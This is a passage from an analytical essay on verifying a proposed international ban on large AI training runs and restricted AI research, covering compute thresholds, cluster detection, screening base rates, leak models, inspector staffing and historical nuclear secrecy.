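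To find the missing gains, they trained transformers of increasing size alongside LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that switching to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. Better balancing model size against the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. With all other improvements included, the total reduction is a factor of about 3,360, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

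The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. The result also depends heavily on how well LSTMs scale, and few people have tried hard to make them scale well. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. Still, if the gain from better algorithms grows with computation, that would explain why progress looks so much faster at large companies. The team estimates that for a developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have been worth a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 from better hardware.

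Scher cites this work to support his view that large-scale tests would be easier to detect. Gundlach and colleagues also argue that some excellent ideas may look mediocre or even harmful in a small experiment, so a laboratory with a few chips would discard them.

The two changes that they consider most important give this argument mixed support. The transformer's eight-chip experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in all. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as an LSTM at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. A small group could easily notice an advantage that large, although it became more valuable at larger scales. Chinchilla scaling supports Scher's argument better. An earlier team had recommended the wrong balance between model size and data, partly because its experiments were too small, and Barnett puts the work that corrected it at about 10²³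 FLOP. That much computation would take eight H100s nearly ten months.

Past innovations may also favour large developers because large developers paid for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed such algorithms because computing power was growing. If so, researchers under a cap on computing power would look for methods that work on small clusters. There is no good evidence of how many they would find, because few people with talent and money have had reason to look.

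*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that "meek" models, which developers train on modest budgets, will eventually catch up with the frontier, even if progress is scale-dependent. Keeping new methods secret could slow smaller developers a lot, but the argument still holds in the long run as long as some progress keeps reaching the whole field. A ban on publishing frontier research would try to stop that progress from spreading. It would help against small groups even if many violations went unnoticed, because each group would have to make its own discoveries.

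The two studies therefore answer different questions about how many groups a regime must watch. Thousands of groups could probably come up with a promising idea, but far fewer could prove that it works in a large model. The 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP that existed in mid-2025 came from at most 100 developers, and probably many fewer, since the big companies had several each. Other organisations may have had enough chips to train such a model but not done so. A regime could concentrate on the organisations with large clusters if it accepted that some untested ideas would escape. It might then miss an idea as important as the transformer, if that idea worked well enough in a small experiment to need little further proof.

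### The 16-chip threshold

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would not need approval. Inspectors can't measure the computation done on clusters they don't know about, so the draft would also require every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that they can visit.

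The hardware limit follows from how long 16 H100 chips would take to reach 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit precision, which uses less exact numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 percent utilisation, or half the chip's rated 8-bit speed, and call this "realistic but optimistic". Each chip would then deliver about 989 trillion FLOP per second, and 16 chips would deliver about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

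A forbidden training run that takes two years on 16 chips is unattractive, though not impossible. Continued algorithmic progress would shorten it. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes two years to train today would take eight months with next year's methods.

The threshold offers less protection against people who modify an existing model. Many capable models are already free to download, and the draft would ban further training of them above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues consider it feasible to prevent large modifications of these models, but the hardware limit would delay this kind of violation by only about 73 days, the time sixteen H100s would need to reach 10²³ FLOP.

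Requiring groups to declare clusters larger than 16 H100s offers even less protection against research. Of the 23 innovations for which Barnett gives hardware figures, 15 used the equivalent of 16 H100s or fewer, so their inventors could have worked without declaring a cluster. Gundlach and colleagues base their estimate of a 3,360-fold gain on a scale of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which was typical of notable models in 2023 but which 16 H100s can now reach in under ten days. Researchers need many runs to compare methods, but a patient group could learn in a year whether an idea held up at the scale of a few years ago. Only ideas whose benefits appear at larger scales would require larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

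Scher and colleagues know that a limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. They chose it partly because that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists own them, and partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find. They expect that the limit might have to drop to eight. A run would then take twice as long, but 13 of the 23 innovations would still be achievable, and monitors would have to find clusters that Scher calls "effectively undetectable".

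### Finding clusters of different sizes

Large clusters are easy to find because they use so much electricity. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares one chip's power consumption to that of an average American home. A site with several hundred thousand chips therefore uses as much power as a small city, and needs large transmission lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. An underground site would still need power. By the page's calculation, running 10,000 chips on diesel generators would take about one tanker truck of fuel a day, which people would notice.

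The table shows how long clusters of each size take to reach the two thresholds, how hard Scher and colleagues think the clusters would be to find, and when their plan would have the authorities register them all.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of locating | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | easy | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | probably fairly easy | day 1 |
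| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | unclear | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | may be quite difficult below this size | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | likely to be challenging | year 2 |

These are informed judgements, since nobody has tried to find every cluster in a country. The middle of the schedule looks optimistic because the plan allows ten days to register all clusters above 1,000 chips, and its authors do not know how easy clusters of that size are to find. But they expect governments to start looking before the agreement takes effect.

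The methods for finding clusters also change with the clusters' size. Scher and colleagues rate satellites and electricity data as useful mainly for clusters of 10,000 chips or more. To find clusters of 100 chips, authorities would depend much more on sales records, compulsory reporting, informants and investigations of the black market. A satellite can find a data centre without its owner's cooperation, but compulsory reporting works only with owners who obey the law or fear getting caught, and sales records help only if someone kept them and the buyer still has the chips. A determined government could also undermine the search on its own territory, so the plan has foreign intelligence services check the results.

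The uncertain middle of the table matters because a good model may not need a giant cluster. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bases its confidence about detection on leading models needing over 100,000 chips to train. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s and performed no better. Training in 60 days would require about 1,900 chips for DeepSeek-V3 and 21,000 for Llama 3.1 405B.

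Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and research before the final training run would also have needed chips. Companies now train their best models on far larger clusters. Even so, it seems that a model close to the frontier of late 2024 could have been trained on a cluster of a size that Scher and colleagues are unsure monitors could detect. Monitors who looked only for sites with 100,000 chips would have missed it.

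### How many clusters there are

Scher and colleagues fit a Pareto distribution to data that Pilz and colleagues collected on AI supercomputers. This distribution describes quantities such as wealth, where a few large holdings make up most of the total. From the fit, they conclude that most chips are in a small number of large clusters, so monitors could secure most chips quickly. Most clusters, however, are small and would take much longer to register. Scher and colleagues do not give the number of clusters of each size, which a budget for this work would require.

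The number of small clusters depends on how steep the curve is. In a Pareto distribution, the number of clusters larger than x is proportional to x⁻ᵏ, where k is a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 100 clusters above 10,000 chips. If k is 1, it has 62,500 clusters above 16 chips. If k is 0.5, it has 2,500. A government could inspect 2,500 sites without much trouble, but inspecting 62,500 would be much harder. Data on supercomputers are a poor guide to which value of k is closer to the truth, because they contain little information about clusters of a few dozen chips.

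Inspectors stationed only at five leading AI developers would probably have missed most of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of that capacity, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Their share may have grown since, because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding capacity faster than the rest of the world. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing regular estimates for five of the top developers with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which should make such changes easier to track.

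Many of the remaining chips belong to companies that rent them out, so the number of laboratories does not determine the number of sites. A thousand research groups might share one data centre. The draft agreement would encourage such sharing, because Scher and colleagues want clusters below 1,000 chips to move into larger monitored facilities, where their owners could keep using them over the internet. There would be fewer buildings to inspect, but inspectors would still have to work out what each group was doing.

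Some chips are missing from the official records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. That range spans 900,000 chips, enough for 90 clusters of 10,000 or more than 56,000 clusters of 16. Most of the smuggled chips are presumably now in ordinary commercial data centres, and satellites could help find the large data centres. To find the small ones, a government would have to rely on people who know where the chips went, such as dealers, technicians and the researchers who use them.

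## What mathematical models say about false alarms, leaks and staffing

A government monitoring 5,000 or 70,000 researchers can estimate how many innocent people it will suspect and how many inspectors it will need. It can also estimate, much less reliably, how long a covert project could go without a leak. The calculations are simple, and most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs, which nobody has yet measured for AI research.

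### Few violators among many innocent people

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people are doing restricted research, and that monitors have a test, perhaps an interview or a scan of someone's code, that flags 90 percent of violators and 1 percent of innocent people. If N people take the test, including all 20 violators, it flags 18 violators and 0.01 × (N − 20) innocent people. Testing more innocent people therefore adds false positives without catching more violators.

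| People tested | Violators flagged | Innocents flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (about the technical staff of the leading companies) | 18 | about 50 | 27% |
| 70,000 (about the attendance at top conferences) | 18 | about 700 | 2.5% |
| 10 million (people with basic technical knowledge) | 18 | about 100,000 | 0.02% |

Investigators could look closely at 68 people. In the largest group, only one flagged person in about 5,600 would be a violator, so a flag would be almost no help in finding violators.

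The table keeps the number of violators at 20 to show the effect of group size alone, but a government would widen its list because it expected to find more violators. Suppose 15 of the 20 worked for the leading companies and the other five were elsewhere among the 70,000. Extending the test from 5,000 people to 70,000 would catch four or five more violators on average and flag about 650 more innocent people, or roughly 144 for each extra violator. That might be acceptable if flagged people only received a phone call, but not if they were suspended.

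Even with a good test, flags also become less reliable as more people obey the law. If a ban deterred 99.9 percent of people, as Yudkowsky and Soares guess, there would be five violators among 5,000 researchers, and more than nine in ten flags would be false. If 10 percent of the researchers violated the ban, the same test would flag 450 violators and 45 innocent researchers, so more than nine in ten flags would be correct.

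Repeating the test each year makes this worse. If errors were independent from one year to the next, about 9.6 percent of innocent people, or some 480 of the 5,000, would fail at least once in ten years. If errors were not independent, fewer people would fail, but the same ones would fail repeatedly, probably because their lawful work resembles restricted research.

### The evidence from polygraph screening

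Polygraph screening gives some idea of how well a real test performs. A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, used polygraphs to look for spies among its scientists and asked the National Research Council to review the evidence.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and treats this as better than a real polygraph could be expected to achieve. If examiners set the test to catch most spies, 8 of the 10 fail, along with 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it to limit false positives, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The second setting classifies over 99.5 percent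 of people correctly even though it misses most of the spies.

The illustration above therefore assumed a generous level of accuracy. If 5,000 researchers included 20 violators, a polygraph as good as the one in the Research Council's example would flag either 16 violators and about 800 innocent people or 4 violators and about 19 innocent people, depending on how it was set.

Real screening would probably do worse. The committee measured accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four of them also included the general questions that screening requires. An examiner investigating a theft can ask whether someone took a particular file home, but one looking for unknown spies has to ask whether someone has ever revealed secrets, and an honest person may be unsure of the answer. The committee found no agency with clear, stable criteria for judging such answers.

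This problem could be especially serious for AI research. Telling restricted research from controlled research takes technical judgement, so a researcher who adjusted a training method might not know whether she had improved it in a forbidden way. She might look nervous when she had done nothing wrong, or sincerely deny breaking the ban when she had broken it. Precise rules would help researchers and examiners.

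The committee also worried that well-prepared spies could learn to pass the test. It thought screening probably deterred some violations and prompted some confessions, but only because people believed the polygraph worked. It feared that the same belief would make officials neglect other precautions. The committee's chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, said in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) that national security was too important to be left to the polygraph, which he called a "blunt instrument".

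The department scaled back its screening but did not abandon it. According to an *Albuquerque Journal* editorial reproduced by NMSR (2003), a New Mexico group that promotes science, the department would test 4,500 scientists instead of more than 20,000. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives, but it makes each flag more reliable only if the remaining group contains a larger share of spies. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still set out options ranging from expanding the programme to ending it.

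Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require polygraphs for all their staff. He proposes research into better lie detection and thinks that even an unreliable signal could usefully prompt further investigation. The National Research Council would accept roughly that use. It says that if agencies use polygraphs for screening at all, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation and never directly to action against an employee.

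### Adding more tests

Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for the patients who test positive. The Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. Monitors of AI research would be in a better position, because experiments tend to leave code, notes and records of chip use that an inspector can check.

Suppose everyone flagged in the first example takes a second test with the same error rates, and anyone flagged twice takes a third. If the tests' errors are independent, each flag multiplies the odds that a person is a violator by 90 (0.9 divided by 0.01).

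| People tested | Violators and innocents left after one test | After two tests | After three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 18 and 50 | 16 and 0.5 | 15 and almost none |
| 70,000 | 18 and 700 | 16 and 7 | 15 and 0.07 |
| 10 million | 18 and 100,000 | 16 and 1,000 | 15 and 10 |

With 5,000 people, counting only those who fail two tests as suspects leaves almost no innocent suspects, but about four of the 20 violators escape instead of two. Monitors who would rather miss fewer violators could give everyone both tests and investigate anyone who failed either. That would catch 99 percent of violators but flag about 2 percent of innocent people.

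The improvement depends heavily on the two tests making errors independently. Two programs that scan code might both mistake the same lawful method for a forbidden one, and someone who is anxious in an interview will probably be anxious during a polygraph too. If half of the innocent people who failed the first test also failed the second, 25 of the 5,000 and 50,000 of the 10 million would remain under suspicion. Combining an interview with chip records should work better than combining two interviews, because their errors have different causes. The Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods in security screening, but found no serious studies of how well this works.

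Weak tests are more useful against teams, since monitors need to identify only one member to find the rest. With the stricter polygraph setting in the Research Council's example, each violator has a 20 percent chance of failing. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 colleagues failed would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. Testing 5,000 people would produce around 23 suspects, few enough to investigate properly. This approach could work against a secret team inside a declared organisation. It would work less well against a state, which could prepare its staff or keep them away from the examiners, and it would not help against someone working alone.

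### How long a covert project could stay secret

Monitors may also learn of a covert project because someone talks. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how long secrets last, mainly to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing would have been exposed.

The model assumes that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that none of N people does so in a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as the average rate at which leaks occur. For a group of constant size, the chance of exposure by year t is then

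1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]).

When the group is small, the chance of exposure is close to N × p × t, so doubling the number of people, the leak rate or the time roughly doubles it.

To estimate p, Grimes took three scandals and assumed that the chance of exposure was at least one half by the time each came out. For PRISM, the NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, he counted 30,000 people over six years, which gives a p of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶. For the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, he counted 6,700 people over 25 years and got almost the same value. For unsound forensic work at the FBI, he counted 500 people over six years, which gives 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest value to give the conspirators every advantage.

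| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure, PRISM value of p | Chance of exposure, FBI value of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.8% | 38% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 9.6% | 97% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 18% | over 99% |

A covert project with 200 members, about the size of the team that Moonshot AI credited on Kimi K2, would almost certainly stay secret for five years with the PRISM value. With the FBI value, it would have about a one-in-five chance of exposure in that time.

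Grimes's original paper contained a mathematical error, which *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) explained with a graph. When the group shrank as its members died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out eventually fell, which is impossible. Grimes had multiplied the elapsed time by the current leak rate, as though the group had always been its current size. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces that product with the integral ∫₀ᵗ[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁽ˢ⁾]ds, which adds up the rate over time, where N(s) is the size of the group at time s. The formula for a group of constant size does not change.

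A real project would change in size, so the corrected version applies. If a project grew steadily from nobody to 5,000 people over five years, its chance of exposure with the PRISM value would be about 5 percent instead of 9.6 percent. Turnover raises the chance of exposure, because people who leave still know the secret. If a project kept a staff of 200 but replaced 15 percent of them each year, about 500 people would know the secret after ten years, and the chance of exposure would rise from 0.8 to 1.4 percent.

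The value of p is a much bigger problem than the calculus. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so the true leak rate may be lower. Grimes concedes that his sample could bias the estimate upwards, but thinks his other choices more than offset this.

One of those choices was to count everyone at an institution as a conspirator. The 30,000 people in the PRISM estimate were the NSA's whole staff, but Robbins suggests that only hundreds, or even tens, may have been involved. If 300 people knew, p would be a hundred times higher, and a 200-person project would have about a one-in-three chance of exposure within five years. The two biases point in opposite directions, and no one knows which is larger. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes,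 2021) uses the corrected formula but takes the leak rate from the earlier paper, so it adds no evidence on this point.

All three scandals were also American. People in a closed state may have fewer journalists to approach and face worse punishments for leaking. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Grimes's estimate may therefore apply least to the government most likely to run a covert project.

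Hagen also points out that many conspirators need secrecy only until they have achieved their goal. If a covert AI project needs two years, a leak in the third year comes too late to stop it. With the PRISM value, a project with 5,000 people would have only a 4 percent chance of exposure within two years. A government could not responsibly rely on leaks alone unless it had a way to make them much more frequent.

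Rewards for informants might raise the leak rate p. Scher suggests following the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Nobody has measured how much such payments would raise p in a secret weapons-style project. A tenfold increase from the PRISM value would raise the five-year chance of exposure to 60 percent for a project of 5,000 people, but to only 4 percent for one of 200. For an even chance of exposing the 200-person project within five years, p would have to be about 1 in 1,340, roughly 180 times the PRISM value and three times the FBI value.

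Someone also has to take the informant seriously. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI scandal, sent his superiors hundreds of letters between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored him. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, and Peter Buxtun went to the press only after his managers had dismissed his concerns. In both cases, the information was available years before anyone acted on it. An authority responsible for investigating such reports might have ended both scandals sooner.

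Some reports would be false. If one in a thousand of the 70,000 people made a mistaken or malicious report each year, investigators would have 70 false leads to follow. That seems a manageable amount of extra work for finding a project that inspectors would otherwise miss.

### How many inspectors a regime would need

If inspectors work 220 days a year, a regime that spends d inspector-days a year on each of N people needs N × d / 220 inspectors. Two days per person would allow time to prepare for an interview, conduct it and check the answers against a few records. The table adds 20 days for each person flagged in the first base-rate example. Both allowances are assumptions, and the number of inspectors scales directly with them.

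| People monitored | Inspector-days for routine checks | Inspectors for routine checks | Extra inspectors to follow up flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | about 45 | 6 |
| 70,000 | 140,000 | about 640 | 65 |
| 10 million | 20 million | about 91,000 | 9,100 |

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is equivalent to about 64 people in the field for 220 days each, though the agency needs more inspectors than that because they also prepare visits and analyse the results. Routine checks on 5,000 researchers would take less time than the IAEA spends in the field. Checks on 70,000 would take ten times the IAEA's field time, and checks on 10 million would take about 1,400 times as much as the IAEA's.

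The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons. In its budget decision for 2026 and 2027, the OPCW (2025) plans 210 inspections of chemical industry sites in the first year and 241 in the second. It allots €33.2 million to verification in 2026, or about €158,000 per industry inspection, which overstates the cost of each visit because the money also pays for other verification work. At the same price, visiting each of the roughly 2,600 research groups estimated from the NeurIPS papers once a year would cost about €410 million. Governments could easily afford that if they thought the danger was serious, but it is nearly five times the OPCW's whole budget of €82.9 million.

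Inspecting computer clusters would need more staff. The IAEA's 14,000 days covered a little over 1,300 sites, or about 11 days per site. The earlier illustration gave a range of 2,500 to 62,500 clusters above 16 chips, which at that rate would take from around 120 to about 3,100 full-time inspectors. A cluster of 20 chips should take less time to inspect than a nuclear plant, so these are probably overestimates.

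Finding suitable people may be harder than paying them. The OPCW (2025) reported that 11 new inspectors had completed their initial training, and a regime that needed 640 would have to train 58 groups of that size. The inspectors would also need to recognise forbidden research, so many would have to come from the population they were inspecting. A staff of 640 would equal about 2.5 percent of the NeurIPS authors. Recruiting that many seems feasible, especially if a ban had just put many researchers out of work, but a staff of 91,000 would be more than three times the number of authors.

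Both existing agencies have funding problems. The OPCW's decision calls on 32 member states to pay overdue contributions. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets, and says that improvements to its methods increasingly depend on voluntary contributions. A new inspectorate would presumably compete for funds from the same governments.

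More inspectors would not necessarily find covert projects. In 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. In 61 others that had accepted the same expanded inspection rules, it could confirm this only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material. Inspectors of AI research would face the same difficulty, and they would have no rare physical material to look for.

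### The cost of watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the most extreme form of monitoring in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would happen if technology reached a level at which some discovery would almost certainly devastate civilisation by default. He argues that a general ability to prevent this would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance.

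One possibility he describes is a wearable "freedom tag" that would record everyone all the time. According to Futurism, the tags would send images and sound to monitoring stations. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a press account posted to a futurist mailing list, reports his estimate that tags at $140 each would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output.

For 7.7 billion people, roughly the world's population in 2019, the tags would cost about $1.1 trillion. That was around 1.2 percent of world output at market exchange rates, or under 1 percent after adjusting for local prices, so the estimate is roughly the right order of magnitude. It assumes that a cheap device can collect useful recordings and that something can interpret them.

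Recordings of AI research would be difficult to interpret, because a camera would mostly show people typing. If 20 of 8 billion people were violators and a test caught 18 of them, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 440 million for even half of the flags to be correct. If software instead flagged 1 percent of people each day and a human took ten minutes to check each one, the monitoring stations would need about 2.8 million staff. Their wages might well be affordable, but strangers would look through the recordings of 80 million people a day.

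Critics have mostly questioned whether the benefits would justify such power. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the harms and benefits and concludes that constant worldwide surveillance is not currently a good idea. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critical reply, one commenter objects that people often misread Bostrom. According to the commenter, Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary only in a particular case, such as a biological technology so powerful that one malicious user could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom himself says the strength of the argument is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he also discusses the dangers of surveillance.

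As long as dangerous AI systems still require thousands of chips and a skilled team, a monitoring regime can miss some small violations and still prevent a catastrophe. If one person with a laptop could cause one, monitors would have to catch every violator, and the case for watching everyone would be much stronger.

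## What past controls on weapons and cryptography research detected and missed

The leak rates in those models come from three American scandals, none of which involved a secret weapons programme. Governments have spent decades hiding, hunting for or trying to suppress research on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and encryption, and that history is better evidence of what exposes covert projects. It includes several attempts to stop scientists from publishing, which a ban on AI research would also have to do.

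### The physicists who stopped publishing

The physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to keep nuclear research secret years before anyone knew how to make a bomb. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed the campaign from private papers and interviews. In 1935, Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists found the idea alien and correctly thought that the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work.

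He tried again in early 1939, after the discovery of uranium fission. He and a few other refugees won over the nuclear group at Columbia University, a laboratory in Washington, the editor of *Physical Review* and two leading British physicists. Under the plan, authors would submit papers as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but journals would delay printing them. A three-man team in Paris, led by Frédéric Joliot, declined to join. Joliot had little sympathy for secrecy and doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees only loosely attached to Columbia. If others published first, his team might lose funding. An inaccurate American press release had also convinced the team that the main result was already public.

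In April 1939, the team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. The estimate was too high, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

A second attempt succeeded. In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his position on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. Within a few weeks, his committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government help. German troops were overrunning France by then, and Breit told the editors he expected the withheld papers to appear eventually with their original dates. The group that discovered plutonium that December could not publish the details until after the war, as Jeremy Bernstein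 recounts in *Secrets*. *Physical Review* printed the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

The silence probably hurt the German effort. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to withhold the measurement but agreed to do so. German physicists later got the measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. But just as Breit was starting, two physicists in Berkeley published the first step on the route to plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. This supports McGinnis's point that scientists cannot always predict which discoveries will matter.

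American physics in 1940 was much easier to censor than AI research is now. Nearly all the country's important physics papers passed through one editor's office, whereas an AI researcher can post a paper or code online without anyone's approval. Even in that small field, a single team caused the first plan to fail. Szilard also noticed that physicists who were not yet established lost more by not publishing than famous ones did, and he suggested paying the less established ones extra. A ban on AI research would create the same problem for its youngest researchers.

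### What missing papers can reveal

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals and concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942, about 22 months after Breit began writing to editors, Flyorov wrote to Stalin to urge him to start one too. The physicist Rudolf Peierls tells the story in The New York Review of Books (1995).

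Peierls thinks it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a British committee's report that a bomb was feasible. A spy in London first confirmed Britain's plans in September 1941, seven months before Flyorov's letter, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Both scientists and spies prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, according to the Wilson Center's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the programme.

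Americans had also not responded to Flyorov's own discovery. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes Kurchatov's biographer Igor Golovin as saying that the lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. But the blog also offers a different explanation, that Americans had good reason not to reply to Soviet scientists after Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler.

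Monitors of AI research could look for similar gaps in publication, but one researcher's silence is weak evidence of covert work. Suppose a fifth of the 25,700 NeurIPS authors publish nothing in a given year because they have changed jobs or their experiments have failed. Monitors would have to check more than 5,000 people to find a covert team of perhaps 168. The leading companies already keep much of their work unpublished for commercial reasons, so monitors could infer very little from their silence.

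Flyorov had a much clearer signal because almost everyone in a field had stopped publishing at once. Under a ban, that signal would be lost, since law-abiding researchers would also stop publishing on forbidden subjects. Monitors might still notice if several specialists in one country stopped publishing even on permitted subjects at about the same time, and could reasonably ask where those people now worked.

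Censors can also draw attention to what they want to hide. In 1945, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project. Arnold Kramish, an American analyst, later concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied it in great detail and had very probably noticed passages the Americans hoped would be overlooked. Alex Wellerstein cites this on his blog Restricted Data as an example of how visible attempts at secrecy attract interest. A public list of restricted AI research would have the same drawback, because readers could learn from it which methods governments considered most powerful.

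### Iraq's hidden factories

During the 1980s, Iraq built an undeclared nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA monitored its declared reactor fuel. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) estimates that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and personnel between 1981 and 1991 were worth $5–10 billion. The programme had about 160 times as many people as Moonshot AI credited on Kimi K2.

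Journalists had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors. The inspectors first looked for centrifuges, which many countries use to enrich uranium. Iraq did have a centrifuge project, but it had made more progress with electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then dropped. Davis and Kay say that the electromagnetic factory put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from enough material for a bomb.

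American analysts had discounted this method as slow and inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. An engineer who defected after the war told them about it and said that large parts of the programme had survived the bombing. He was one of at least three knowledgeable officials who fled. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* adds that the technical details of the old American method had been public for decades.

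Iraq then disclosed its work in stages. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, its foreign minister described what he called a peaceful programme to the United Nations on 7 July 1991. In August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, officials gave the IAEA information that they said he had ordered them to withhold. They revealed a crash programme begun soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. By then, inspectors with exceptional powers had been working in the country for four years.

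Iraq's programme, with factories and 27,000 people, had therefore kept most of its work hidden for about a decade, even though foreign inspectors were visiting the country. Analysts had assumed that Iraq would choose the method they considered best, and people monitoring AI could easily make the same error. If they assumed that every dangerous project needed a giant data centre, they could miss one that used a slower or less familiar approach.

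### Reading the scientific literature

After Iraq, the IAEA offered countries an Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear work and give inspectors wider access. The agency also searches scientific papers, news reports and trade records for signs of undeclared activity.

South Korea is a useful test of these methods. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, the country ratified the protocol in February 2004, made its first declaration that August, and admitted to small experiments that it should have reported at the time. Researchers had enriched 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers and, in 1982, had separated a small amount of plutonium. The government said it had neither authorised the work nor known about it.

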